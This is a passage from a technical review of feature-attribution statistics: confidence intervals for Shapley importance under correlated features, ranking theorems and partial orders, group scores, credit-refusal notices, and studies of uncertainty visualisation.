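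Another possible cause, which fits the numbers closely, is that the standard error measures variation between rows but leaves out the error from sampling only 30 orders. At a correlation of 0.9, x₁ explains (2 + 0.9)² = 8.41 if it enters before x₂, because it also carries most of the information in x₂. If it enters after x₂, it adds only 4(1 − 0.9²) = 0.76. The true importance is the average, 4.585, but each random order gives one of these two widely separated values with equal probability.

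The formula doesn't index the orders by row, which suggests that many rows share them. If each of the three parts uses its own 30 orders for all its rows, the estimate depends on 90 coin tosses. This gives it an extra standard deviation of 3.825/√90 = 0.40, however many rows there are. Combining this with the reported standard errors gives the predictions in the last two columns.

| Rows | Reported standard error | Actual standard deviation | Actual coverage | Predicted standard deviation | Predicted coverage |
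|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 76% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 62% | 0.45 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 46% | 0.43 | 51% |

The missing error would explain almost the whole shortfall, so little of it would be due to the copula. Gnasso varied the number of orders and also replaced the fitted copula with the true distribution, but ran both tests only with independent features. In that setting x₁ adds 4 in every order, so neither test could have detected the problem. The paper calls the estimator consistent near collinearity because its bias vanishes, but consistency also requires the spread to shrink. If this explanation is right, the spread cannot fall below 0.40 with a fixed number of orders. The discussion recommends using at least as many orders as rows, but the simulations used fewer.

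Results for linear regression show that high correlation need not ruin coverage. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained*, divide the R² of a regression among its features. They compute every subset, so there is no error from sampling orders. In simulations with three features and more than 100 rows, coverage stayed at about 90% or higher even when all the correlations were 0.99. They also derive the covariance between the scores, which allows a test of whether two features differ in importance:

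Z = (difference between the scores) / √(variance₁ + variance₂ − 2 × covariance)

### Remedies for the short intervals

For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting a single score for the group of correlated features, or replacing the standard error with a bootstrap estimate. A group score works under either explanation, because x₁ and x₂ together explain 8.6 of the variance whichever enters first. The bootstrap would include the missing error only if each repetition drew new feature orders.

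The paper also suggests a more flexible copula. That is unlikely to help in this simulation, because the features are normal and the Gaussian copula already has the right form.

If sampled orders are the cause, a remedy that takes less computation is to use each order together with its reverse, much as Covert and Lee pair each subset with its complement. x₁ comes before x₂ in one order of each pair and after it in the other, so in this simulation every pair averages exactly 4.585. With only five features, the program could also evaluate all 32 subsets. An analyst can check for the problem by rerunning the estimator on the same data with new orders. If the score changes by more than expected from the standard error, the interval is too short.

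This check would be useful for the California housing data, where Gnasso reports that all eight features are highly significant. Total rooms, total bedrooms, population and number of households all reflect the size of a district and are strongly correlated. The reported standard errors for these four features are 6% to 11% of their scores and may well be too small.

### A wrong copula, and a comparison with marginal intervals

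Fitting the wrong form of copula causes a different error. In another simulation, x₁ and x₂ followed a Clayton copula, which makes low values more strongly dependent than high ones, but the estimator fitted a Gaussian copula. On average, the score of x₁ was too low by 0.11 and that of x₂ too high by 0.09, so most of the error came from assigning some of x₁'s importance to x₂. Coverage was 80% for x₁ and 88% for x₂.

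Some of this shortfall may have the same cause as before, because the dependence in this simulation is about as strong as a normal correlation of 0.87. But any bias from the wrong copula would remain even if the program used every order, and more rows would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Gnasso proves that this bias is at most proportional to the square root of a standard measure of the distance between the true copula and the best Gaussian one. A nearly correct copula therefore causes little bias, but the bound's constant is usually too large to give a useful margin of error.

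In the earlier comparison of marginal and conditional importance, the conditional intervals for x₂ excluded zero in every dataset, so a test against zero reliably detected that x₂ was informative. But only 70% of those intervals contained the true value of 1.28, which made them a poor guide to how informative x₂ was. Coverage for x₁ was 77%.

The marginal intervals had at least 90% coverage for every feature. This is consistent with both explanations of the undercoverage, because the marginal version doesn't need conditional draws and, in this model, each feature adds the same amount in every order.

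### Intervals that xplainfi withholds

Software can make all these intervals look equally trustworthy. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) are unusually careful about this in their R package, *xplainfi*. It computes marginal and conditional versions of SAGE, a Shapley method that divides a model's accuracy among its features. The researchers who introduced SAGE also proposed intervals based on how much the scores vary across sampled feature orders. Burk and colleagues use this variation to decide when to stop computing, but they do not offer the intervals for inference "because their coverage is unclear".

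This policy is sensible because variation across orders mainly measures whether the computation has run long enough. If the rows share their orders, Gnasso's standard error captures variation across rows but omits variation across orders, while Williamson and Feng's formula includes both. An interval that omits either source can look more precise than it is.

The package provides other intervals, and its guide from mlr-org explains their limits. In one example, a random forest predicts an outcome from four features, two of them correlated at 0.7, and permutation importance is computed on 15 random splits of the data. Treating the splits as independent gives a standard error of 0.07 for the importance of x₁, while the overlap correction described earlier gives 0.21. The guide calls the interval based on the smaller error invalid and presents the range of scores across splits only as a description.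 For tests based on the errors of individual rows, the software prints a warning unless the analyst uses a single held-out test set.

### What fixed-model intervals leave out

Burk and colleagues distinguish three targets: one fitted model, the models that a learning algorithm tends to produce, and the true relationship in the population. Gnasso's intervals concern the fitted model. They don't account for variation from training on a different dataset or with a different random seed, for other models that predict equally well, or for any difference between the model and the true relationship.

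For example, suppose the true relationship is 2x₁ + x₃ but the fitted model is 2x₁ + 1.1x₃. The importance of x₃ is 1 in the population and 1.1² = 1.21 in the model. As the analyst uses more rows to explain the same model, the interval narrows around 1.21 and eventually excludes 1. Whitehouse and colleagues target the population importance, though under the marginal definition, so they include a correction for errors in the learned relationship.

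A fixed-model interval can also make a useless feature look important. The mlr-org guide trains one forest with all four features and others that each omit one, then compares their errors on a single test set. x₄ has no effect on the outcome, yet the 95% interval for the increase in error without it runs from 0.018 to 0.039. This is probably because the forest software, by default, lets each split choose from two features when there are four but only one when there are three, so the smaller forest may predict worse whichever feature is missing. The interval correctly describes the difference between these two forests, but taking it as evidence about x₄ would be a mistake.

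## Rankings with ties and scores for groups of features

A ranking usually orders every pair of features, even when there is little evidence about which of the two matters more. An analyst can avoid this by leaving some pairs unordered or by giving correlated features a joint score.

### A theorem about rankings

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that a single ranking sometimes cannot do everything that readers expect of it. Their theorem concerns global importance and uses three conditions:

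- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j more importance than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair.

Suppose feature j is more important than feature k in one good model, f, but less important in another, f′. By the theorem, no ranking can then meet all three conditions.

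The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must rank one of the two features higher, say j. A stable ranking must then also rank j higher for f′. But f′ gives k more importance, so a faithful ranking must rank k higher for f′, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts k higher instead, the same argument applies to f.

The proof was verified with Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The Lean files contain 305 results, some of which depend on assumptions about how boosted trees choose their splits, but this theorem needs only the premise that two models disagree. The proof doesn't use correlation, which matters only because it makes such disagreements more likely.

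The theorem doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness to f requires ranking j above k, and faithfulness to f′ requires ranking k above j, so no single ranking can be faithful to both models. A tie fails as well, because this definition of faithfulness requires an order. Completeness matters only under a weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking never puts a feature above one that is more important in the model. The paper uses this weaker definition elsewhere, when it counts a tie as perfectly faithful. Under the weaker definition, dropping any one of the three conditions removes the conflict.

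A single ranking cannot match two models that rank the features differently. This is a problem only for someone who needs one ranking to fit every model. An auditor needs a ranking that is faithful to the deployed model and changes if retraining changes the model. A scientist needs a ranking that is right about the world, even if some accurate models disagree with it. The paper describes faithfulness as a goal for explaining one model and stability as a goal for explaining a class of models. The conflict between them would affect a lender that retrains its model every month but keeps the same importance chart in its documentation.

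They also argue that standard training methods always produce such disagreements when features are correlated. But their proof works only if swapping the two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and few real pairs are that similar. In one of their simulations, with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects of 1.5 and 0.5, retraining never reversed the two features' ranking. An analyst therefore has to check which pairs the good models disagree about.

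### Keeping the orderings that all good models share

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose a ranking method that can leave some pairs of features unordered. Their example uses five neural networks trained on simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ play identical roles and have a correlation of 0.75. For an input where the two features were equal, the average attribution was 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁. Four of the networks ranked x₂ higher, but the fifth, which had the second-lowest test error, ranked x₁ higher. All five ranked both features above x₃, and this is the only ordering Laberge and colleagues would report.

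The full method considers the whole Rashomon set, with accuracy measured by training loss. For each prediction, it works as follows:

1. Check that all these models put the prediction on the same side of the average. If they don't, report nothing.
2. Keep a feature only if its attribution has the same sign in all the models.
3. Rank one feature above another only if its absolute attribution is at least as large in every model.

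The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features are not ranked against each other. In the paper's diagram of this order, arrows point from more important to less important features.

A class usually contains far too many models to check one by one, but the analyst only needs the most extreme. If x₁ still beats x₂ in the good model that is least favourable to x₁, it beats x₂ in all of them. For linear models, there is a formula for the extremes. Let β̂ be the coefficients of the best-fitting model, A the matrix of average products of the centred features, and a the weights that define the quantity of interest. Among the good models, that quantity ranges over

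aᵀβ̂ ± √( extra loss allowed × aᵀA⁻¹a )

For example, take the earlier outcome x₁ + x₂ plus noise, where both features have variance 1, and allow an extra squared error of 0.05. For a person who is 2 above the mean on x₁ and 1 above it on x₂, the attributions are 2β₁ and β₂. Their difference is 2β₁ − β₂, so its weights are a = (2, −1).

| Correlation | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Difference | Result |
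|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 to 2.45 | 0.78 to 1.22 | 0.50 to 1.50 | x₁ above x₂ |
| 0.5 | 1.48 to 2.52 | 0.74 to 1.26 | 0.32 to 1.68 | x₁ above x₂ |
| 0.9 | 0.97 to 3.03 | 0.49 to 1.51 | −0.50 to 2.50 | No order |
| 0.99 | −1.17 to 5.17 | −0.59 to 2.59 | −3.74 to 5.74 | Neither feature appears |

At a correlation of 0.99, the diagram is empty because each feature's attribution is positive in some good models and negative in others. The two features together raise this person's prediction in every good model, by between 1.38 and 4.62, but the method has no way to report this.

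There is also a shortcut for random forests. Laberge and colleagues train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that contains at least m of them. A forest's attribution is the average over its trees, so the lowest attribution any such forest can have is the average of the m lowest tree attributions.

The method is guaranteed to be more cautious than averaging. Any ordering it reports also appears when an analyst ranks features by average attribution or average rank, as long as all the averaged models are in the good set, because if every model ranks x₁ above x₂, so does the average. But the guarantee doesn't give a probability that a reported ordering is true. That would require a tolerance derived from statistical theory, like the one in the frequentist method of Marx and colleagues. Laberge and colleagues instead plot how many statements remain at each tolerance and look for a bend in the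 curve.

They tested the method on census data, using forests of at least 798 trees to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The method kept about 54% of all possible statements. For one high earner, education ranked first and marital status second in every forest, but the order of age, occupation and working hours varied between forests.

They also fitted models to imitate COMPAS scores and used them to explain the gap between two defendants' scores. A 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences scored 6, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences scored 3. The best-fitting model attributed part of the gap to race, but some models with a loss at most 2% higher gave race a negative attribution. Age had the largest attribution in all of these models. They warn that their models used 7 features, while COMPAS uses 137.

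A third test, on house prices, did not include the hardest case, which is highly correlated features. Before fitting any models, the authors removed one feature from each pair with a correlation above 0.55 because they expected such pairs to increase the disagreement.

Laberge and colleagues defend requiring unanimity, which may seem too strict because one model in a thousand that ranks two features differently is enough to remove their ordering. They argue that this model is still a good one, and that majority orderings can be inconsistent. Suppose three models rank three features as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three models put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority orderings form a cycle.

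### Confidence intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Confident Feature Ranking*, leave pairs undecided for a different reason. They explain one fixed model and ask whether there are enough rows to tell which of two features is more important on average. Each row provides an importance for every feature, such as its absolute SHAP value. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each pair of features, compute the difference in importance in every row. Divide the mean difference by its standard error to test whether it differs from zero.
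2. Correct for the number of tests. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large.
3. Count the significant results. A feature's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of features that are significantly more important. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number that are significantly less important.

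The probability that every interval contains its feature's true rank is at least 95%. An interval can miss only if at least one significant result is in the wrong direction, and Holm's method keeps the probability of any such error to at most 5%. The features whose intervals reach the top five also include the true top five with at least 95% probability.

Rank intervals lose some information that a diagram with arrows would keep. Suppose x₁ is significantly more important than x₃ and no other difference is significant. The intervals are then 1 to 2 for x₁, 1 to 3 for x₂ and 2 to 3 for x₃. The intervals for x₁ and x₃ overlap, even though the difference between these two features is significant.

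In Neuhof and Benjamini's tests on simulated importance values, the intervals contained all the true ranks in nearly 100% of cases. The target was 90%, so the intervals were wider than necessary. Neuhof and Benjamini also give an example in which coverage can fail because the importance values have an extremely long tail. For a model of bicycle rentals, two rankings that differed only in the order of "working day" and "month" came up 69% and 29% of the time in samples of 50 rows. The intervals reflected this uncertainty and were narrower with 1,000 rows.

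These tests reveal little about correlated features because they varied the correlation between importance values, not between features, and the simulations with trained models used independent features. The intervals, like Goldwasser and Hooker's ranking test, describe a single model, so they don't reflect disagreement between models.

To include disagreement between models, Neuhof and Benjamini also apply the procedure to a set of retrained models, using each model in place of a row. The intervals then describe the average over retrained models, and they were narrower with 40 models than with 10. Like the Z-test discussed earlier, these intervals don't show whether individual models agree on the order. Adding models to Laberge and colleagues' diagram, by contrast, can only remove orderings.

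Leaving some pairs of features undecided makes the remaining orderings more reliable, but it can remove a large share of the ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a simulation with features correlated at 0.5. When every pair was ranked using averages over 25 models, repeating the procedure reversed 3.8% of the orderings. Ranking two features only if their confidence intervals didn't overlap cut this to 0.2%, but only about 22 of the 40 pairs were ranked.

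### The Bank of England staff simulation

Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England's staff found in *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026) that complete rankings can be badly wrong even when most correlations are weak. They simulated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the true ranking was known. In one version the features were independent. In the other, the median absolute correlation between features was about 0.20, and a smaller number of pairs had stronger correlations.

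They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, and explained each with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. They then measured how well each method's ranking agreed with the true ranking for the top ten features, where 1 means perfect agreement. They repeated the whole experiment 500 times.

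Agreement was close to 1 when features were independent, but the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were correlated, and in some runs agreement was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect moved up.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that even mild correlation makes these methods unreliable. Their simulation doesn't quite show this, because features can be nearly collinear even when the correlation between each pair is low. For example, the sum of 25 independent features with equal variances has a correlation of only 0.2 with each of them, but is exactly determined by all 25 together. A better measure would be how well each feature can be predicted from all the others together, which Cickovic and Serafino don't report.

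Suppose a linear regression is fitted to 50,000 rows, a feature and the noise both have variance 1, and the other features explain half of that feature's variance. The standard error of the feature's coefficient is then about 0.006. With coefficients this precise, rankings should be nearly perfect unless the true coefficients are almost tied or the features have very different variances. If the rankings for linear regression were also poor, mild correlation alone would be an unlikely cause.

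### Treating correlated features as one player

Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting explanations for groups of features, such as socioeconomic status or credit behaviour. Each group then enters the Shapley formula as a single player.

In the worked example, f = 2x₁ + x₃, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. If x₁ and x₂ form a group, there are only two players. The pair explains 4 units of variance, x₃ explains 1, and all three features explain 5, so

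pair: ½(4 − 0) + ½(5 − 1) = 4

x₃: ½(1 − 0) + ½(5 − 4) = 1

The marginal and conditional definitions give different scores for x₁ and x₂ separately, but both give these group scores because x₃ is independent of the pair. If x₃ had a correlation of 0.3 with x₁ and no link to x₂ except through x₁, the marginal scores would be 4.6 and 1.6 and the conditional scores about 4.5 and 1.7. Grouping therefore works best when the correlations between groups are weak.

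Group scores also vary much less between equally accurate models. At a correlation of 0.99, the pair's score is 4 in the models 2x₁ and 2x₂, and 3.98 in the model x₁ + x₂. Grouping shortens the error bars too. In the earlier regression with 100 rows, the standard error for one person was 1.42 for each feature's attribution and 0.20 for the total of the two. A chart could therefore show one bar with a short error bar instead of two bars with long ones.

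Another way to score a group is to add up its members' Shapley values. In the worked example this gives the same result, 2.72 + 1.28 = 4, but the two methods can differ when features interact. Suppose the model is x₁·x₂·x₃, and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. None of the variance is explained until all three features are known, so each feature gets a third. The values for x₁ and x₂ add up to two thirds, but the pair gets only half when treated as a single player. Analysts should state which method they used in the chart's caption.

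### Choosing the groups

Aas and colleagues suggest forming the groups by clustering features according to how strongly they depend on each other. They recommend doing this once for the whole dataset, because groups that changed from person to person would make explanations hard to compare. Their mortgage example used twelve groups. Grouping also helps when many near-copies of a feature split the credit, as in the earlier example with a hundred copies, because a list of the top ten features might otherwise include none of them.

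The results depend on how the algorithm forms clusters. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and so do x₂ and x₃, the correlation between x₁ and x₃ can be as low as 0.62. Some algorithms put all three in one group, while others separate x₁ from x₃. Algorithms that compare features in pairs can also miss the sum of 25 features described above. Subject knowledge can help, but Cickovic and Serafino warn that with many correlated variables, defining meaningful groups can become a research project of its own.

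Larger groups also tend to get longer bars, so an analyst could move a group to the top of the chart by adding more features to it. To prevent this, analysts should define the groups before computing any attributions and list each group's members next to its bar.

### BlockCIR

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, propose a group score that is much faster to compute because it needs only one prediction per row. They first centre each feature and the model's output by subtracting the midpoint between the quartiles. They then multiply the two in every row. The product is positive if the feature and the output are both high or both low. A single feature's score is

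CIR = ½ × (1 + sum of the products / sum of their absolute values)

A score of 1 means the feature and the output always move together, 0.5 means they show no overall tendency to move in the same or opposite directions, and 0 means they always move in opposite directions. BlockCIR, the version for groups, uses the same formula but adds up the products for all the features in the group.

This makes BlockCIR a weighted average of its members' scores. In the worked example, x₁ scores 0.99, x₂ 0.94 and x₃ 0.82. The pair scores 0.97, less than x₁ alone. Averaging prevents copies of a feature from inflating the group's score, but the score doesn't measure how much of the prediction the group accounts for. It also doesn't show which features the model uses, since x₂, which the model ignores, scores higher than x₃, which it uses. A feature with a strong negative effect scores close to 0, so it would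 appear at the bottom of a sorted chart.

On simulated gene data with correlated blocks, Sengupta and colleagues found that scoring by group kept most of the leading features in place. They describe the scores as measures of association, not causation. When they predicted the outcome from only the eight top-ranked features, accuracy across their classification datasets averaged 62% using CIR's rankings and 77% using those from permutation importance.

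*Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) uses the name BlockCIR for a different calculation, designed for groups that are independent of each other. This calculation combines the group's features into the weighted sum most closely aligned with the output, then scores that sum as one feature. In the worked example, the best weighted sum is x₁ itself, so the pair scores 0.99.

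### What a group score hides

The main disadvantage of a group score is that it doesn't show which member the model uses. Suppose x₁ is income, x₂ is a protected characteristic such as race, coded as a number, and the two are strongly correlated. The pair scores 4 whether the model is 2x₁ + x₃ or 2x₂ + x₃. A lender that ignores race and a lender that uses race in place of income would have the same chart. An auditor therefore needs the marginal attributions of the individual features, which distinguish the two lenders.

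Separate attributions can also mislead, because a model may use a substitute for the protected characteristic. In the census study, Laberge and colleagues examined a woman who earned more than $50,000, although the model gave this a low probability. Gender's attribution was close to zero in every forest, and the researchers suggest that a company could use this in court to argue that none of its models relies on gender. But the models also used relationship status, which in this dataset distinguishes husbands from wives. A group score for gender and relationship status would have shown how much the two mattered together. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore ask for both the group score and the separate attributions.

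A group score is not enough for notices to people who are refused credit. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which have a correlation of about 0.85. Depending on the random seed used in training, the notice cites either insufficient income or excessive debt relative to income. In the paper's simulation, the stated reason varied between models for 28% of refusals at a correlation of 0.9, for none at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, and for 20% at 0.3.

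They propose averaging over 25 models and telling the applicant that income and the debt ratio are jointly the main risk factors. They call this notice compliant, but that is a legal question that statistics can't settle. The notice could also be inaccurate, because only one model made the decision. If that model uses income but not the debt ratio, an applicant who reads the notice might spend a year paying off debts, apply again with the same income and get the same score.

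The reasons in a notice should therefore come from the deployed model's own marginal attributions, computed with enough samples that repeated runs give the same order. If income and the debt ratio both contribute substantially in that model, the notice can list both. The lender can still use a group score in internal research to test whether ability to repay matters more than, say, length of credit history.

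## Plots that show how correlated attributions trade off

In the experiments in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts judging whether a case is risky see the model's score, a bar chart of Shapley attributions and a few written reasons, much as they would in professional risk tools. A waterfall chart places the same bars end to end, starting at the average prediction and ending at the prediction for that case.

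Neither chart normally has error bars, but *To Trust or Not* (Cohen, Byon and Huan) adds them. Its neural network uses 129 features to predict how many more flights a jet engine will last. The chart has an error bar for each of the leading features and one for the total, which accounts for correlations between the attributions' errors. These error bars cover only the random sampling inside the Shapley calculation. The exact total is known because it is the model's own prediction, so the total's error bar measures how far the sampled attributions are from adding up to that prediction. The total's standard error was 5.4 flights with 10 samples and 1.8 with 100.

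A separate error bar for the total is even more useful when the uncertainty comes from finite data and two features are nearly collinear.

### An example with seven designs

Suppose a credit score depends on salary and income, which have a correlation of 0.99, and the earlier regression with 100 rows estimates both coefficients at 0.5. For an applicant one standard deviation above the mean on both features, each estimated marginal attribution is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.71, and the correlation between the two errors is −0.99. The sum of the two attributions is 1.0, with a standard error of only 0.10.

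The table shows six joint draws, each a pair of attributions that is plausible given the data. The last column adds each row's salary value to the next row's income value, wrapping from the last row to the first, as if the two errors were independent.

| Draw | Salary | Income | Sum | Sum with mismatched rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | −0.09 | 0.96 | 2.50 |
| 2 | −0.39 | 1.45 | 1.06 | 0.09 |
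| 3 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.91 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 1.71 | −0.69 | 1.02 | 2.77 |
| 6 | −0.07 | 1.06 | 0.99 | −0.16 |

Separate error bars show the information in the salary and income columns but not which values belong together, so a reader can't tell whether the sum varies as in the fourth column or the fifth. The next table compares separate error bars with six other designs.

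| Design | What it would show here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Error bars | Two bars of 0.5, each with an interval from −0.89 to 1.89 | Hides the trade-off and the well-known sum |
| Scatter plot with a 95% region | A thin ellipse from about (−1.2, 2.2) to (2.2, −1.2) | Ten features need 45 plots |
| Repeated bar charts | Salary and income bars that change from chart to chart, and a sum bar that hardly moves | Room for only a few draws |
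| Animated draws | The same charts, one after another in the same place | Takes time and doesn't work on paper |
| Quantile dotplots | 20 dots for each attribution, 5 of them below zero | Each plot covers one quantity |
| Rank ranges | "1st or 2nd" for both features | Shows neither sizes nor the sum |
| One bar for the sum | A bar of 1.0 with an interval from 0.80 to 1.20, labelled "split undetermined" | Hides that one attribution may be negative |

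Repeated bar charts show the trade-off even to readers who don't understand correlation. According to the review *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024), plotting samples from a distribution makes a pattern disappear when the uncertainty is high. In this example, salary and income are each larger in three of the six draws, so the ranking disappears. Six charts are still enough to show that the sum is stable, since 95% of draws fall within 0.2 of 1.0. They are too few to estimate how often salary ranks above income, because the standard error would be about 20 percentage points.

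An animation can show many more draws. Each frame must take the salary and income attributions from the same draw, because drawing them separately would give the result in the last column of the first table. The draws must also come from a method that doesn't understate the uncertainty. With the ridge models described earlier, the animation would be misleadingly steady around the wrong split.

A quantile dotplot divides a distribution into equally likely parts and draws one dot for each, so readers can count dots instead of judging areas. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance. Separate dotplots for salary and income hide the trade-off between them, just as separate error bars do, but an analyst can add one dotplot for the sum and one for the difference. All 20 dots for the sum lie between 0.80 and 1.20, while the dots for the difference are split evenly around zero.

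A waterfall chart can show the trade-off if the analyst draws an interval around the running total instead of around each bar. The running total is 0.5 ± 1.39 after salary and 1.0 ± 0.20 after income, so the interval widens and then narrows. This works only if the correlated features are next to each other. If an unrelated feature comes between them, the interval stays wide until income is added.

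The single bar for the sum is the easiest to read, but labeling the split "undetermined" could mislead readers. The data rule out extreme splits, such as 5 for salary and −4 for income. In about 48% of draws, one of the two attributions is negative, so the label also shouldn't imply that both are positive.

### Experiments on judging which quantity is larger

The main evidence for animation comes from an experiment that used plots of seawater measurements, not feature attributions. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, recruited 288 people online and assigned 96 to each of three designs. Hypothetical outcome plots are animations whose frames each show one draw, here for 0.4 seconds. Violin plots are shapes whose width shows how common each value is. The error bars covered 95% of the measurements.

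Participants saw the concentrations of two chemicals, A and B, and estimated how many times out of 100 a sample would contain more B than A. In a final task, they estimated how often B would be the largest of three. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The last column, which is not from the study, shows the error of someone who answers "50" every time.

| Task | Correct answer | Animated draws | Violin plots | Error bars | Always "50" |
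|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, means 5 apart, standard deviation 15 | 59 | 11 | 37 | 38 | 9 |
| Independent, means 10 apart, standard deviation 10 | 76 | 13 | 35 | 42 | 26 |
| Independent, means 5 apart, standard deviation 2 | 96 | 9 | 45 | 54 | 46 |
| Correlation 0.95, means 5 apart, standard deviation 15 | 85 | 10 | 63 | 60 | 35 |
| Three independent quantities | 66 | 14 | 37 | 36 | 16 |

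The fourth task is the most relevant because error bars and violin plots contain no information about the correlation. But the missing information accounts for less than half of participants' error. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) recommends comparing people's performance with what a rational agent could achieve in the same experiment. An agent who read the error bars perfectly and assumed independence would answer 59, as in the first task, and be wrong by 26 points, while participants were wrong by 60.

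Participants who saw error bars would have done better in every task by ignoring them and answering "50". Many gave answers below 50 even though B had the higher mean. Hullman and colleagues suspected a mistake in their instructions or recording but found none, and they speculate that many participants had no idea how to make a good guess. The experiment is strong evidence that untrained readers can answer such questions from an animation, but weaker evidence about how readers who understand error bars would compare.

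The animation was worse for estimating a single mean, a task that matters for attribution charts. When the values varied widely, participants' estimates were off by 9.6 units with animated draws, 4.2 with violin plots and 2.1 with error bars, which marked the mean. An animated attribution chart should therefore keep a fixed mark at each estimate.

Near-collinear features also raise a different question. The positive correlation in the fourth task made the order more certain, but the negative correlation between attribution errors makes it less certain. For example, if the estimates for salary and income were 1 and 0 instead of 0.5 each, salary would rank higher in 76% of draws, compared with 84% if the errors were independent. This drop is modest compared with the tenfold fall in the standard error of the sum. The participants never had to judge a sum, so the experiment doesn't show that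 people would notice a stable one.

Perceptual Edge's *HOPs, Skips, and Jumps to Silly Visualizations* dismissed the study as "nonsense" and its authors as naive about how people use charts in practice. Hullman and colleagues themselves raise a more specific objection. They could have plotted B − A directly, which would have made the question easy to answer with static charts too, but they considered this a form of cheating because a chart should help answer many questions. An analyst who already knows that readers care about the sum of two attributions has no reason to avoid plotting it.

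### Experiments on error bars and dotplots

Error bars drawn on solid bars can also mislead readers about which values are likely. In an online experiment reported in *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014), 96 people saw an estimate with its margin of error and a red dot, and rated how likely the dot was as an outcome. With bar charts, they rated dots inside the bar as more likely than dots above it that were equally far from the estimate. The other designs, which were symmetric around the estimate, showed no significant difference. A reader of the salary bar might therefore consider an attribution of 0.2 more likely than one of 0.8, although both are 0.3 from the estimate. Plotting the estimate as a point with an interval avoids this problem.

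Another 96 participants compared two estimates, such as the poll results of two candidates. Those who saw bar charts were slightly more confident in their predictions, even when the difference between the estimates was not statistically significant. In those cases, their confidence averaged 4.42 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.15 for the other designs.

The polling version contains a trade-off like the one between salary and income, because the two candidates' shares always added up to 100. If one share is too high by 3 points, the other is too low by 3. The standard error of their difference is therefore twice that of a single share, not 1.41 times as for independent estimates. Correll and Gleicher compared confidence with a two-sample test, which treats the shares as independent, so even their benchmark overstated how certain the leads were.

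The best evidence on quantile dotplots comes from a study of decisions about when to catch a bus. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) analysed data from 408 participants. Each saw up to 40 predictions of when a bus would arrive and chose when to be at the stop. They earned money for spending their time well and lost some for waiting or missing the bus. The study compared displays without uncertainty, three kinds of text, intervals, density curves, cumulative curves, and dotplots with 20 or 50 dots.

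By the last decision, people who used 50-dot plots made choices worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty. Their choices were also more consistent. People who used cumulative curves, which show the chance that the bus has yet to arrive, did nearly as well. People who read text giving the time for an 85% chance of catching the bus improved little over the trials.

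Fernandes and colleagues built on earlier work in which people estimated probabilities about 1.15 times more precisely from dotplots than from density curves. That advantage disappeared when a small screen held too many dots. These are modest gains on questions about one quantity. The bus riders also learned the outcome after every decision, which helped them improve, whereas people who read attribution charts rarely find out the true attribution.

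### Later studies

Later work partly supports these findings. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites several evaluations in which people made better judgements with quantile dotplots than with intervals. In a study by Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, participants estimated how much a new player would help a fantasy sports team and decided whether to pay for that player. Dotplots led to the least biased estimates, but other designs led to the least biased decisions. Most participants said they judged the visual distance between the two distributions, regardless of the uncertainty.

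The researchers in this study shuffled the animation's frames to minimise any apparent correlation between the two quantities. That was right for their task, because the quantities were independent, but an attribution chart animated this way would hide the trade-off between correlated attributions.

Animation may not always be necessary. In *When do data visualizations persuade?* (2023), participants reported how sure they were about the relationship between two variables before and after seeing a chart. Showing many possible trend lines made them less sure than showing a single line. Animating the lines one after another, instead of showing them all at once, made no credible difference.

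Zhao and Berger (2025) compared animation with side-by-side static images more directly in *Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions*. Participants searched coloured maps drawn from the same distribution for a region whose values rose and fell together. They noticed such a region more often with the side-by-side images, but marked its position more accurately with animation, where they didn't have to align separate images.

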